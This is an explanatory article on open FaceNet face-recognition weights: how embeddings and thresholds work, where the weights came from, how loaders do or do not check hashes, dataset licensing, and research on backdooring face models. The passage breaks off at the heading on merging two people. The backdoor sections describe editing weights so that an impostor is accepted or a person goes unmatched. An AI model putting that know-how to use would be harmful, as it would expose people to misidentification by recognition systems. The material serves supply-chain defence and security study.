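# Open-source face-recognition models such as FaceNet: pretrained weights, supply-chain trust and tampering

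## How a face-embedding model recognises people

FaceNet is a face-recognition method from Google, which Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin described in *FaceNet* (2015). The name now also refers to publicly downloadable neural networks that other people built along similar lines and trained on public photo collections. Users download a checkpoint, which is a saved file of weights, the learned numbers that determine what a neural network does. A programmer who loads this file can have a working face recogniser within minutes without collecting any photos, but is trusting whatever the file's makers, and anyone who handled it after them, put into it.

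A face-embedding model, also called a face feature extractor, converts a small picture of a face into a short list of numbers called an embedding. Two photos of the same person should produce similar embeddings, and photos of two different people should produce dissimilar ones. The model needs no list of names. Ordinary code around the model, not the model itself, identifies people by comparing embeddings.

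### From photo to decision

The software first finds the face in the photo and cuts it out. Schroff and colleagues ran a face detector over each image and resized a tight crop of each face to between 96 and 224 pixels a side, depending on the network. The network then computes the embedding of the crop, which in the original FaceNet has 128 numbers. The code measures the distance between this embedding and another, usually one that it computed earlier from a reference photo. If the distance is below the match threshold, the system treats the two photos as showing the same person.

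The distance has a simple geometry. FaceNet scales every embedding to length one, so each face becomes a point on the surface of a sphere (a sphere in 128 dimensions, but the ordinary kind is a fair guide), and only the direction of the point from the centre matters. For two embeddings u and v of length one, the squared distance depends on nothing but the cosine of the angle between them:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2(u·v) = 2(1 − cosine)

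The cosine here is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two lists. Identical embeddings have a cosine of 1 and a squared distance of 0. The squared distance is 2 for embeddings at right angles and 4, the maximum, for embeddings that point in opposite directions.

Schroff and colleagues printed the squared distances for a handful of face pairs in awkward poses and lighting, and noted that a threshold of 1.1 would classify every pair correctly. In one pair, both photos show the same person and the cosine is 0.61, so the squared distance is 2(1 − 0.61) = 0.78, which is below 1.1 and therefore a match. In another, the photos show different people and the cosine is 0.335, so the squared distance is 2(1 − 0.335) = 1.33, which is above the threshold and therefore not a match.

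Converted to angles, the matching pair is about 52 degrees apart and the other pair about 70, with the threshold at 63. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, examined the angles in a public implementation of FaceNet and explained why two photos of one person can be so far apart. One person's photos fill a cone around a central direction, and in a space with so many dimensions most points in a cone lie near its edge, so even good matches are rarely close to zero degrees. The cones of different people tend to be almost at right angles to one another. The threshold has to fall between the angles typical of matching and non-matching pairs, and a few pairs will always be misclassified.

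A false match treats photos of two different people as the same person, and a false non-match fails to link two photos of one person. The false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that the system accepts as the same person. Loosening the threshold raises this rate and reduces false non-matches, while tightening it does the reverse. Whoever runs the system sets the threshold, usually in its configuration rather than in the weight file.

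The more comparisons a system makes, the lower its false match rate must be. A phone compares its user with one stored face, while a watchlist camera compares each passer-by (the "probe") with a database of reference faces (the "gallery"). If the false match rate is f and the gallery holds N people, the chance of at least one false match in a search is roughly 1 − (1 − f)^N, assuming the comparisons are independent. For a gallery of 1,000, that chance is about 63% if f is one in a thousand and 0.1% if f is one in a million.

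The false match rate also varies between groups of people. In *FRTE Demographics*, part of its continuing test of face-recognition software, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets each algorithm's threshold to give 3 false matches in 100,000 overall, then measures how far the rate departs from that figure by age, sex and region of birth. NIST names thin coverage of a group in the training photos as one cause of these gaps. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the gaps remained in September 2026. A threshold tuned on one population and published with a set of weights may therefore give quite a different false match rate when someone else uses it on another population.

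### Training with triplets

Earlier face-recognition networks learned to sort photos into a fixed set of known people. Their builders then removed the final layer and used the output of an earlier one, often thousands of numbers per face, hoping it would also distinguish people who weren't in the training set. Schroff and colleagues called this indirect and inefficient, and trained the embedding directly.

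Their training examples are triplets. Each has an anchor (a photo of some person), a positive (another photo of the same person) and a negative (a photo of somebody else). The anchor should lie closer to the positive than to the negative, and closer by at least a set margin. Write f(a), f(p) and f(n) for the three embeddings and α for the margin, which Schroff and colleagues set at 0.2. The triplet loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is then

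L = Σ [ ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α ]₊

where the sum runs over the triplets, and the small plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose the anchor and positive are 0.78 apart. If the negative is 1.33 from the anchor, the bracket comes to 0.78 − 1.33 + 0.2 = −0.35, which counts as zero, so the triplet doesn't change the weights. If the negative is at 0.90, it is further away than the positive, but by less than the 0.2 margin, and the loss is 0.08. If the negative is at 0.60, the stranger's photo is closer to the anchor than the second photo of the same person is, and the loss is 0.38. Training adjusts the weights to reduce these losses.

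Most triplets in a large collection are easy ones with zero loss, so the choice of triplets matters a great deal. Choosing the hardest ones causes two problems. Across a whole collection, the hardest cases are mostly mislabelled or badly taken photos. Early in training, the hardest negatives can also make the network collapse and give the same output for every face. Schroff and colleagues report the collapse without deriving it, but the formula suggests a reason. A triplet whose negative lies closer than its positive has a loss above 0.2, whereas a collapsed network has a loss of exactly 0.2 on every triplet because all distances are zero. If the network trains only on such triplets, collapsing therefore lowers its loss.

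As a compromise, Schroff and colleagues trained on batches of around 1,800 photos, which combined about 40 photos of each chosen person with random other faces. They used every anchor–positive pair in a batch and looked for negatives within the same batch. To avoid the collapse, they favoured "semi-hard" negatives, which are further from the anchor than the positive but still inside the margin, like the one at 0.90 above. It is hard to tell how much the triplet loss contributed to FaceNet's success, because they did not compare it directly with the main alternative, a loss on pairs of photos.

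The length of the embedding turned out to matter little. They tried 64, 128, 256 and 512 numbers per face, found no statistically significant difference, and kept 128, which they could store in 128 bytes without losing accuracy. (The public implementation that Zehavi and colleagues used puts out 512.)

### The accuracy of the 2015 system

Most of the networks in the FaceNet paper were trained on a private collection of between 100 million and 200 million face crops of about 8 million people. In a trial with a smaller network, increasing the training set from 2.6 million to 26 million photos raised the share of same-person pairs that the network accepted, at a fixed strictness, from 76.3% to 85.1%. A further tenfold increase added only about one percentage point. Other people produced the public weights that carry the FaceNet name, using different photos, so the 2015 results do not apply to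 those weights.

The best-known of those results is 99.63% on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), then a record. Huang, Ramesh, Berg and Learned-Miller published LFW in 2007 as a research collection of news-style photos from the web. Their page *Labeled Faces in the Wild Home* lists 13,233 images of 5,749 people, of whom 1,680 appear more than once. In the test, a system labels pairs of photos "same" or "different", and its score is the share it labels correctly. Schroff and colleagues picked the threshold on nine tenths of the pairs and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until each tenth had been tested. The best threshold was 1.242 in nine of the ten rounds. That number is risky to copy because the paper defines its thresholds on the squared distance but calls this one a distance. It corresponds to an angle of 68 degrees if it is a squared distance and 77 degrees if it is a plain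 distance.

The 99.63% accuracy also depends on how the photos are cropped. Schroff and colleagues got it by running their own face detector over the LFW photos to improve the crops. With a fixed crop from the centre of each photo, the same network with the same weights scored 98.87%, making three times as many errors. A user who downloads a good checkpoint and gives it poorly cropped photos will see this effect and may well blame the file.

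The same paper reports a harder test on held-out photos similar to the training data. At a threshold strict enough to be useful, with a false-match rate of one in a thousand, the network that reached 99.63% accuracy on LFW accepted 87.9% of true pairs and missed about 12%. The best of the other designs accepted 89.4%.

Even then, LFW had little room left to measure improvement. Of the 13 pairs labelled as the same person that FaceNet rejected, five turned out to be mislabelled. LFW's pairs of different people are random, and two random people are usually easy to tell apart, so other researchers later built a variant using look-alikes. LFW's creators point out that it has very few children, few people over 80 and a relatively small proportion of women, that results on pairs reveal little about how well a model searches a gallery, and that they never meant it for vetting commercial software.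 LFW accuracy is still the figure people quote for downloadable face models, but it is weak evidence of how well they perform.

Face recognition has become much more accurate since FaceNet's 2015 results. In NIST's one-to-one test in 2026, an algorithm that ranked 112th among more than 350 entries on border photos missed 1.08% of true pairs at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. FaceNet missed about one true pair in eight at a false match rate a thousand times as high, though the two results are not exactly comparable because NIST and Google used different photos.

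### One file, many systems

A closed-set recogniser picks from a fixed list of trained identities. For example, a network trained to tell apart a firm's 200 employees has 200 outputs, one per person. Engineers must retrain it when the firm hires someone, and another firm can't use it to recognise its own staff.

Open-set recognition deals with people who were not in the training data, and embeddings make this easy. To enrol a new person, the operator runs one photo through the network and stores the resulting embedding, without changing any weights. Zehavi and colleagues use "open-set" only for the ability to reject unknown people, and "one-shot" or "few-shot" for recognising somebody from one or a few reference photos. A door-entry system needs both abilities. Comparing embeddings against a threshold provides them, which is presumably why many people use "open-set" to cover the two.

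The network needs no training on the people it will later compare, so a single weight file can serve unrelated systems. One operator checks travellers against their passport photos, another searches a gallery of wanted persons, and a third links sightings of an unknown pedestrian across street cameras. Each uses its own photos and sets its own threshold. Training good weights takes a great deal of data and computing (Schroff and colleagues trained for 1,000 to 2,000 hours on a cluster of machines), while downloading them costs next to nothing. System builders therefore have, as Zehavi and colleagues put it, "a strong incentive to use these public models". They often fine-tune the model by training it further on their own examples, typically changing only the last layers and leaving the rest of the file unchanged.

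This also helps an attacker, because someone who alters a popular file does not need to know who will use it, which faces the gallery will hold, or where the operator will set the threshold. Zehavi and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew none of these things, and their attack still worked.

An operator who replaces a suspect checkpoint with another public one has to recompute the whole gallery, and needs to have kept the original photos to do it, because embeddings from separately trained networks are not comparable. Schroff and colleagues found a way to make a new network's embeddings compatible with an old one's, but the new network has to be trained for this, using the old embeddings.

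### Backdoors, and the dangers of a shared file

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only on inputs they choose. The trigger is the pattern or object that activates it, such as a small coloured square in the corner of the image or a particular pair of glasses. Some backdoors need no trigger. Those that Zehavi and colleagues built respond to ordinary, unedited photos of a particular person. One type stops the system from matching different photos of that person, and another makes it treat two chosen people as the same person.

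Researchers use attack success rate and clean accuracy to describe a backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the planted behaviour occurs, where each attempt tests a pair of photos. A backdoor that hides a person succeeds when the system rejects two photos of that person, and one that merges two people succeeds when the system accepts a pair with one photo of each. Clean accuracy, which some papers call benign accuracy, is the accuracy on ordinary inputs that do not activate the backdoor. An attacker wants a high success rate and a clean accuracy as close as possible to the untouched model's, since the user will probably check only accuracy.

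A good score on the LFW benchmark shows that a face model is competent, but it gives almost no information about how the model treats any particular face, so it can miss a backdoor. LFW has 5,749 people. If the backdoor concerns somebody who is not among them, no test pair can activate it. Even a backdoor that merges two people in the collection affects only one of about 16.5 million possible pairs of people. If a tester tried every pair of people with equal weight, the backdoor would raise the false match rate by at most about 6 in 100 million, which is too little to notice in an average.

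Altered behaviour is one of three separate dangers in a shared weight file. It can occur without a malicious program because the file's numbers can have the expected types and positions but differ slightly in value from those that untampered training produced.

Loading a model file can also be dangerous. Some common checkpoint formats can hold instructions as well as numbers, and the loading software executes those instructions. An attacker who controls such a file can therefore run commands on the computer of anyone who opens it, even if the weights are sound. This attack harms the computer and its owner, whereas a backdoor in the weights harms the people who rely on the recogniser's decisions.

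The remaining danger does not require tampering. Anyone with a model's weights can calculate how each small change to a photo moves the embedding. An attacker can therefore practise in private for as long as necessary, on a copy of the target's network or a similar one, and then use the result against the real system. Verifying that a download is genuine does not prevent this, because the attack works just as well with unaltered weights.

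## The released weights: who trained them, on what data, and how they reach users

Google published neither the network that Schroff and colleagues described in 2015 nor the photos that trained it, as the Swiss research institute Idiap notes in its software documentation page *Resnet V1 trained by David Sandberg*. David Sandberg rebuilt the method in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and put his code and trained weights on GitHub. Idiap calls his version the closest open-source implementation. Most files that circulate as "FaceNet" are his, or copies and conversions of his.

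Sandberg released the two best-known sets of FaceNet weights in April 2018 and named each by a date and time. The front page of his GitHub project, *Face Recognition using Tensorflow*, lists 20180408-102900, trained on the photo collection CASIA-WebFace, with an LFW accuracy of 0.9905, and 20180402-114759, trained on VGGFace2, with 0.9965. The names are clumsy but worth keeping, because "FaceNet" alone does not identify a file. An older copy of the page on GitHub shows that Sandberg had already released other models in 2017, including one trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, also lists a "FaceNet" that another programmer trained on a different collection, Glint360K.

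### A classifier without its last layer

The 2015 paper's networks used a design called Inception, in which each block applies filters of several sizes side by side and joins the results. In *Classifier training of inception resnet v1*, Sandberg (2016) reported that when he trained such networks on the public collections he had, the error stayed fairly large even on the training photos. He switched to Inception-ResNet-v1, in which each main block adds its input to its output and so has to learn only a correction.

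He also dropped the triplet loss and went back to the indirect method that Schroff and colleagues had set out to replace, because he found it significantly easier and faster. His networks train as closed-set classifiers, and the 512 numbers that feed the last layer serve as the embedding. If a photo shows person y, and the network's outputs for the K people in the training set are z₁ to z_K, the softmax loss is

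L = −log( e^(z_y) / Σₖ e^(zₖ) )

The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the right person. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over the 8,631 people in VGGFace2's training set has a loss of log 8,631, about 9.06. Training pushes the loss towards zero, which requires the layer before the outputs to separate different people well. That separation carries over imperfectly to people who weren't in the training set.

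The VGGFace2 model took about 30 hours to train on one graphics card, according to Sandberg's GitHub notes, *Training using the VGGFace2 dataset*. Training ran for 275,000 steps of 90 photos each, or roughly eight passes through the collection. Google's networks had needed many times longer on a cluster. So by 2018 anyone with a good graphics card and a copy of the photos could produce a credible "FaceNet", including a malicious one.

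The public weights retain only the 2015 method's comparison of unit-length embeddings by distance, yet they have taken on the paper's reputation. Mixpeek, which sells image and video search, advertises facenet-pytorch, a popular conversion of Sandberg's weights, as a network trained with triplet loss that reaches 99.63% on LFW. Both details describe Google's original network, which the company did not release.

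### Why the LFW score does not identify a file

Sandberg's score of 0.9965 depends on how he ran the test. His script puts each photo and its mirror image through the network, joins the two embeddings, subtracts the average embedding and compares the results by cosine similarity. Without the mirror images, the score is 0.9950.

Pixel scaling matters more, because Sandberg trained these networks on pixel values that he scaled by subtracting 127.5 and dividing by 128. A user who instead rescales each photo by its own brightness and contrast, as Sandberg's older models required, gets an accuracy of 0.9887 from the same file. The share of same-person pairs accepted at a false match rate of one in a thousand also falls, from 98.4% to 92.4%.

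Luck and overlap between the training and test data also inflate the headline figure. It comes from the last evaluation of a training run whose final ten evaluations averaged 0.9950, and Sandberg thought that average better predicted what someone repeating the run would get. He also did not remove people who appear in LFW from the training set, so the test partly measures how well the network recognises people it was trained on.

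Others report different accuracies. Intel's OpenVINO, a toolkit for running neural networks, lists the CASIA-WebFace model at 99.14% in *facenet-20180408-102900* (2018), slightly higher than Sandberg's figure. DeepFace, a Python library that offers many face models through one interface, reports a measured 98.4% for its 512-number FaceNet, against a declared 99.6%. The library's GitHub page, *deepface*, attributes such gaps to differences in face detection and normalisation. A score of 99.1% on LFW shows that a downloaded model recognises faces well, but not that it is the file Sandberg made, because ordinary differences in set-up change the score far more than a narrow backdoor would.

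### One file's route to the user

Sandberg distributed the VGGFace2 model through a Google Drive link, which is preserved in a copy of his front page on Ecosyste.ms. Google Drive lets an owner replace a file without changing its link, so whoever controls that account controls what users download. The front page lists each model's name, score, dataset and network design, but no hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that changes when any part of the file changes.

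A user who compared the download with an older copy could still detect a swap. The makers of digiKam, a photo manager from the free-software community KDE, keep one on their own server. KDE's *Index of /digikam/facesengine/facenet_opencv_dnn/20180402-114759* lists all four files with dates from July 2021. An attacker who took over Sandberg's account today could not change that copy.

Honest maintainers also change download links. In *FaceNet.py*, part of a software package from Idiap, Korshunov (2019) replaced a Google Drive link to a FaceNet model with a Dropbox link in July 2019. The project's history records the change but doesn't establish that both links led to the same file.

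In 2019 Tim Esler copied Sandberg's weights layer by layer into PyTorch, which is now the more common library for research. He published the result as facenet-pytorch and announced it on the PyTorch forum in *Pretrained face recognition net in Pytorch*. A port stores the same numbers in a new format, so its hash differs from the original's even without tampering, and it has to be checked by comparing the two models' outputs.

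Esler ran Sandberg's TensorFlow original and his own PyTorch conversion on the same five inputs, and the embeddings agreed in every printed digit, with a total distance of 0.0000013. The example appears in *Face Recognition Using Pytorch*, the package's page on the Python Package Index (PyPI), from which programmers install Python software. It is good evidence that the conversion was faithful. But the inputs were random noise, not faces, so the test would probably have missed a difference confined to one person's face, and the conversion would have preserved any backdoor already in the TensorFlow file. Esler also published the conversion script, so anyone who has Sandberg's original can repeat the work and look for changes made later.

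The user then downloads the weights, usually without noticing. One line of code that loads the "vggface2" model makes the package download a 107 MB file and cache it for later runs. Esler's *Face Recognition Using Pytorch*, version 0.3.1, still linked to both weight files on Google Drive in September 2019. PyPI publishes a hash for every release of the package, but that hash covers only the code that downloads the weights, because the package is under 2 MB and too small to contain them. The newest release, 2.6.0, dates from April 2024, according to piwheels' *facenet-pytorch*. Its documentation still describes automatic download and caching, but gives no hash for the weights or steps to verify them.

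Fixing the version of the package therefore does not fix the version of the weights. Engineers can easily overlook this. In one set of Chinese instructions on the code-hosting site GitCode, the reader pins Esler's code to an exact revision but downloads the weights from a file-sharing link.

Whoever controls the hosting account can replace the weights file for everyone who downloads it later, while earlier users keep their cached copy. Two computers in one company, running the same release of the same package, may then compute different embeddings. Comparing the two cached files would reveal the difference. An intruder on a single machine can also overwrite the cached file directly, and detecting that change requires hashing the file again and comparing the result with a trusted value.

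### Copies of copies

Many later copies descend from Sandberg's files or Esler's port. One is *facenet_20180402_114759_vggface2.pth* (2018) on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Its description includes thanks to Esler and Sandberg. Hugging Face lists the file's size as 112 MB (107 in the binary megabytes that some software uses) and gives its full SHA-256 hash, which lets users confirm that their download matches the upload. Neither Sandberg's front page nor Esler's documentation gives a hash for checking the upload itself.

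Other copies may be sound, but users cannot tell from the pages that offer them. The GitHub repository *facenet-trained-models* offers both Sandberg models and promises regular updates, although the files date from 2018 and have no reason to change. *facenet_sandberg*, a separate package on PyPI, links to a FaceNet file in a cloud storage account named "redcrossstorage".

A port for R, a programming language for statistics, checks its downloads more carefully. According to documentation built in November 2025, the code in *R/models-facenet.R* downloads the two weight files from the project's own server and compares each file's MD5 hash (an older kind) with one written into the program. If they differ, the program stops and reports a corrupt file. This check detects a file replaced on the server after the maintainers computed its hash, unless someone also changed the program.

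A hash check also doesn't cover what the program does with the file. The R code defines a building block called Block35 but never adds it to the network. In the Inception-ResNet-v1 design, a group of these blocks follows the early layers. The R version leaves that group out and numbers the remaining groups two and three. Unless something outside this code repairs the omission, an R user loads authentic weights into an incomplete network and gets embeddings that differ from Esler's. The documentation still lists Sandberg's figures of 99.05% and 99.65%. This looks like an ordinary programming mistake, but it changes the network's behaviour in a way that a hash check can't detect and Esler's comparison of outputs would have caught.

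### Which loaders check a hash

PyTorch's *torch.utils.model_zoo* describes a naming convention that helps detect replaced weight files. A published file's name should contain the first eight or more digits of its SHA-256 hash, as in resnet18-5c106cde.pth. Because the loader's code contains the file name, the program can hash the downloaded file and compare the result with those digits. This check detects a file replaced on the server by someone who cannot edit the code.

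PyTorch's *Source code for torch.hub* shows that the download function checks a file against the hash in its name only if the programmer sets an option called check_hash, which is off by default. The function never checks a file that is already in the cache. If the option is on but the file name contains no hash, the function downloads the file without checking it and gives no warning.

PyTorch identifies a hash in a filename by looking for a hyphen followed by hexadecimal digits and a full stop. In a file named under Sandberg's scheme, such as 20180402-114759.pt, it would treat the time of day, 114759, as a hash and almost certainly reject the authentic file. The Hugging Face name uses underscores, so PyTorch would find no hash and accept any file.

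Eight hexadecimal digits also allow only about 4.3 billion values. An attacker can vary unimportant bytes of an altered file until its hash begins with the right eight digits, which a modern computer can do without much trouble. The short form therefore protects against accidents and careless substitution, but not against a deliberate attack. Producing an altered file that matches all 64 digits is infeasible.

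InsightFace distributes the widely used ArcFace models. A version of its download code that somebody copied to Hugging Face fetches an archive from the project's GitHub releases and unpacks it, without passing a hash to the download function. If the destination folder already exists, the code just returns that folder. The package could apparently have checked the download, since Tessl, a site with third-party software documentation, describes a function in it for checking SHA-1 hashes.

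An older piece of DeepFace's code, also preserved on Hugging Face, likewise downloads the weights for a model called DeepID if they are missing, then loads them without checking them against a known hash. DeepFace's author later moved the library's weights from Google Drive to GitHub because, according to *Pre-Trained Models for DeepFace* on GitHub, Drive's daily download limit kept locking users out. A Hugging Face user also re-uploaded InsightFace weights because the Drive download sometimes failed. People make many of these copies for convenience, and each one adds another account that someone could take over.

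Checking a downloaded model takes little work, as two libraries show. Idiap's face-recognition package stores a hash beside the address of each model (de Freitas Pereira, 2024, *Coverage for src/bob/bio/face/embeddings/tensorflow.py*). It fetches one of Sandberg's 2017 models over an unencrypted connection, where anyone along the route could alter the file, and the hash allows it to detect the change. UniFace, a newer library, verifies a SHA-256 hash for every file. It tries GitHub first and falls back on a copy at Hugging Face, checking either download against the same hash, so it doesn't matter to the user which site delivered the file.

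The technical obstacle is small. Each model needs one extra line, and whoever writes that line has to start from a file they have reason to trust.

### The photo collections

The first training set was CASIA-WebFace, which Yi, Lei and colleagues (2014) gathered from the web by a partly automatic method. They complained that several groups had reached 97% to 99% accuracy on LFW with private photos while no large collection was public. CASIA-WebFace has 494,414 images of 10,575 people, or about 47 per person. Sandberg trained on the 453,453 images left after face detection. Accuracy improved somewhat when he filtered the collection before training, which suggests that it contained a fair number of wrong labels or unusable pictures.

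VGGFace2, from the University of Oxford, has far more photos of each person. In *Vggface2*, Cao, Shen and colleagues (2018) describe 3.31 million images of 9,131 people, about 363 each, downloaded from Google Image Search. They reserved 500 people for testing and left 8,631 for training. Automatic and manual filtering removed many of the labelling errors, and Sandberg thought so few remained that he did no further filtering.

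Some label noise remains in any collection of this size, and it makes tampering harder to spot because a mislabelled face that somebody planted looks like one that a search engine supplied by mistake. Attackers may not need access to the researchers' computers if they can get their pictures onto the web before a crawl.

Neither method of collection requires contact with the people in the photos. VGGFace2 includes actors, athletes and politicians, whose pictures are easy to find with a search engine, but the availability of those pictures is not evidence that they agreed to train a face recogniser. A person who objects also has little recourse once a network has been trained, because deleting their photos from the dataset does not change the weights.

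It is just as easy to distribute the photos without attaching their terms of use. Oxford required users to create an account before downloading VGGFace2. A torrent listing now offers the collection, including a 38 GB archive of training photos, without requiring an account. The listing's licence field is empty, though its description refers readers to terms on Oxford's website.

### MS-Celeb-1M, a withdrawn collection

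Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, a very large set of celebrity photos, in 2016 and withdrew it in 2019. In *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan used it as one of their case studies of how copies and derived models persist after a dataset is withdrawn.

Idiap's loader offers several networks trained on MS-Celeb-1M whose names date them to May and June 2021, two years after Microsoft withdrew the dataset. The same package still includes Sandberg's 2017 model, 20170512-110547. DeepFace's 128-dimensional FaceNet model may well be the Sandberg model under another name, because the declared accuracy of 99.2% and the embedding length both match.

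Some models named after a different dataset were also trained on MS-Celeb-1M. In GitHub's *VGGFace2 Dataset for Face Recognition*, the Oxford team offers several "VGGFace2" networks that it first trained on MS-Celeb-1M and then fine-tuned on its own photos. On a harder benchmark than LFW, at a false match rate of one in a thousand, the extra training raised the share of true pairs that one design accepted from 88.8% to 90.8%. Users who want to avoid the withdrawn MS-Celeb-1M photos have to check the "Pretrain" column to see which networks used them.

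Some documentation is vaguer. A page on DagsHub, another site for sharing models and data, tells readers to download a collection "such as CASIA-WebFace, VGG-Face and MS-Celeb-1M". A note then reports that the authors have retracted "the dataset", but doesn't specify which one.

After a publisher withdraws a face dataset, weights trained on it continue to work. But an auditor looking for tampering needs the photos to check the weights against their stated training data, and can no longer get them from the official source.

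### Open face models in 2026 and their licences

FaceNet is now one of many options. DeepFace wraps eleven face-recognition models, including two versions of FaceNet, and UniFace offers newer families such as ArcFace, AdaFace and EdgeFace. The code and the weights often have different licence terms. InsightFace's code is under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, but its pretrained models are for non-commercial research only. This includes the models that the software downloads automatically on its first run, so a company that installs the library can receive weights it isn't allowed to use commercially.

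| Weights | Licence as stated | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg's FaceNet, in Esler's port | MIT, for the package | VGGFace2 has separate terms of use |
| ArcFace, from InsightFace | Non-commercial research only | The code is MIT |
| AdaFace | MIT | UniFace records none |
| EdgeFace, from Idiap | BSD 3-Clause (permissive) | UniFace records none |
| SphereFace and MobileFace, in UniFace | Unresolved; the source repository is MIT | Trained on MS1M-V2, which InsightFace limits to non-commercial research |

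MS1M-V2 is a cleaned-up version of MS-Celeb-1M, so it also contains photos from the withdrawn collection. UniFace's maintainers warn that a repository's permissive licence does not always cover its weights, because the training photos may carry their own restrictions. Unusually, they list such cases as unresolved instead of guessing.

The licence terms for Sandberg's weights change from one copy to the next. Sandberg asked users to credit the makers of the training data. Esler's package uses the MIT licence, and the GitHub re-host that promises regular updates uses the WTFPL, a joke licence that permits anything. None of these people took the photos, and a re-hoster can't grant rights they never held. The licence on a copy is therefore weak evidence of what a company may do with the weights, and it doesn't show who has handled them.

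### Testing a file against its stated origin

Users can check some of the documents' claims against the files. Esler's VGGFace2 file includes the classifier's last layer, which has 8,631 outputs, the number of people in the training part of VGGFace2. The CASIA-WebFace file has 10,575 outputs, which also matches its dataset. The file sizes are consistent with these counts. Each output needs 512 weights and a bias, at four bytes each, so 1,944 additional people should add about 4 MB. Esler lists the VGGFace2 file at 107 MB and the CASIA-WebFace file at 111 MB.

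These checks would catch a mislabelled download or a crude fake. A tester who has the VGGFace2 photos could also run them through the network, including its last layer. If each output responds to the right person, the network must have learned to recognise those people during training, and VGGFace2 is by far the most likely source. The test would not show what else was in the training data.

Retraining can't verify a copy of the weights either, even though Sandberg published the exact command he used. Training starts from random weights and flips photos at random, so a second run produces different weights that perform about as well but can't be used to check the file number by number. If somebody had trained Sandberg's file a little further on a few hundred altered photos and uploaded it under the old name, it would have the same layers, the same size and very probably an LFW score within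 the range that honest users already report.

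## Experiments that alter finished weights

Anyone who has a finished model's file can tamper with it by editing the weights directly, without further training. Knowing what to edit is hard because no single weight in a face-embedding model represents a person, and most arbitrary changes make the network worse for everyone. One team tried random changes until some of them helped an impostor. Another used the geometry of embeddings to work out the change it wanted, which was far quicker and far more effective.

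### A random search for helpful errors

In *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, Dumford and Scheirer (2018) imagined an attacker who has broken into the computer that runs a face-recognition system. He wants the system to accept his undisguised face as that of a particular enrolled user while treating everyone else as before. Dumford and Scheirer compared the altered network to a rootkit, malicious software that hides on a machine and preserves an attacker's access to it.

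The researchers tested a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, with public weights trained on VGGFace2. It turns each face into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. They enrolled 500 people by storing the average embedding of 100 photos for each, and chose a match threshold. The unaltered system had a modest accuracy of 88.7%.

The search changed only the network's first layer. A program picked 1% of that layer's weights at random, added random amounts to them and ran about 10,000 photos through the altered network. After several tries, it kept the change that worked best for the impostor and built on it with another random selection of weights. A couple of hundred tries took 12 to 18 hours, even on graphics processors.

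A change that lets in one impostor may well let in others or lock out real users. The program therefore discarded any candidate whose accuracy on everyone else fell by 1.5 percentage points or more. This kept the ordinary error rates roughly steady, so an operator who watched only overall performance would have had little reason for suspicion.

Dumford and Scheirer tried 150 pairs of impostor and target. For 38% of the pairs, they found an altered network that accepted the impostor more than 15% of the time, which they called a plausible result. For 15% of the pairs, the rate reached at least 40%, which they called a success, and a few networks reached 75%. At a 40% rate, an intruder who can try three times gets in with a probability of 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, if the tries are independent.

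Still, the search failed for most pairs. Dumford and Scheirer were confident that different settings would eventually work for any pair, but they didn't show this. They also don't mention using separate photos for the final scores. If they used the same photos to choose the best of several hundred random changes and to measure its success, the result would look better than it is. The 1.5-point allowance is also generous. For a FaceNet file with a published LFW score of 99.65%, a drop that large would multiply the errors by about five. A careful user might notice, though scaling the pixels wrongly already lowers accuracy by about half as much.

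As a simple defence, they suggested hashing the model file from time to time and comparing the result with a known good value. An intruder who controls the operating system can defeat this check by feeding it a saved copy of the original file. An attacker who openly publishes a "new" version of a model doesn't need to bypass the check.

### Hiding a person by removing a direction

Zehavi and colleagues studied an attacker who downloads a good public model, alters its last layer and uploads the result as a fine-tuned version. The attacker needs photos of the people he wants the model to get wrong, but of nobody else, and does no training. The team called the method weight surgery and tested it on both sets of FaceNet weights in Esler's PyTorch port.

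The embeddings of two photos of the same person are similar mostly because they share a component along the central direction of that person's cone. If the network can no longer represent that direction, the embeddings lose most of their similarity.

A three-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose two photos of one woman have the embeddings (0.1, 0, 0.995) and (−0.1, 0, 0.995). Their cosine is −0.01 + 0.99 = 0.98, an angle of about 11 degrees, so any sensible threshold accepts them as a match. If the third coordinate is then set to zero for every face, her embeddings become (0.1, 0, 0) and (−0.1, 0, 0). Only the small difference between the photos remains, perhaps due to pose or lighting. The embeddings now point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, and after the software scales them back to length one, they are as far apart as two embeddings can be.

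Removing the third coordinate does not affect the match between two photos of a man with embeddings (0.995, 0.1, 0) and (0.995, −0.1, 0). That coordinate is already zero in both, so their cosine similarity is 0.98 before and after.

Real cones are much wider than this, but the same reasoning applies. One matching pair in the FaceNet paper has a cosine of 0.61. If each embedding has a component of 0.78 along the person's central direction, and the remainders are unrelated, the shared part accounts for the whole cosine, since 0.78 × 0.78 is 0.61. Removing the shared part leaves only the unrelated remainders. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unlike in three, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle, so the squared distance rises from 0.78 to about 2, well beyond a threshold of 1.1.

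The change barely affects recognition of everyone else. An embedding has a squared length of 1 across 512 dimensions, so on average only 1/512 of a random face's squared length lies along the removed direction. By Zehavi and colleagues' formula, removing it increases the squared distance between two typical photos by a factor of about 512/511. A pair at 0.78 moves to 0.7815, so only pairs already very close to the threshold can switch between match and non-match. Recognition suffers more for people whose embeddings lie near the hidden person's direction. These might include relatives or look-alikes, but an average over random faces would barely show the effect on them.

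### Merging two people

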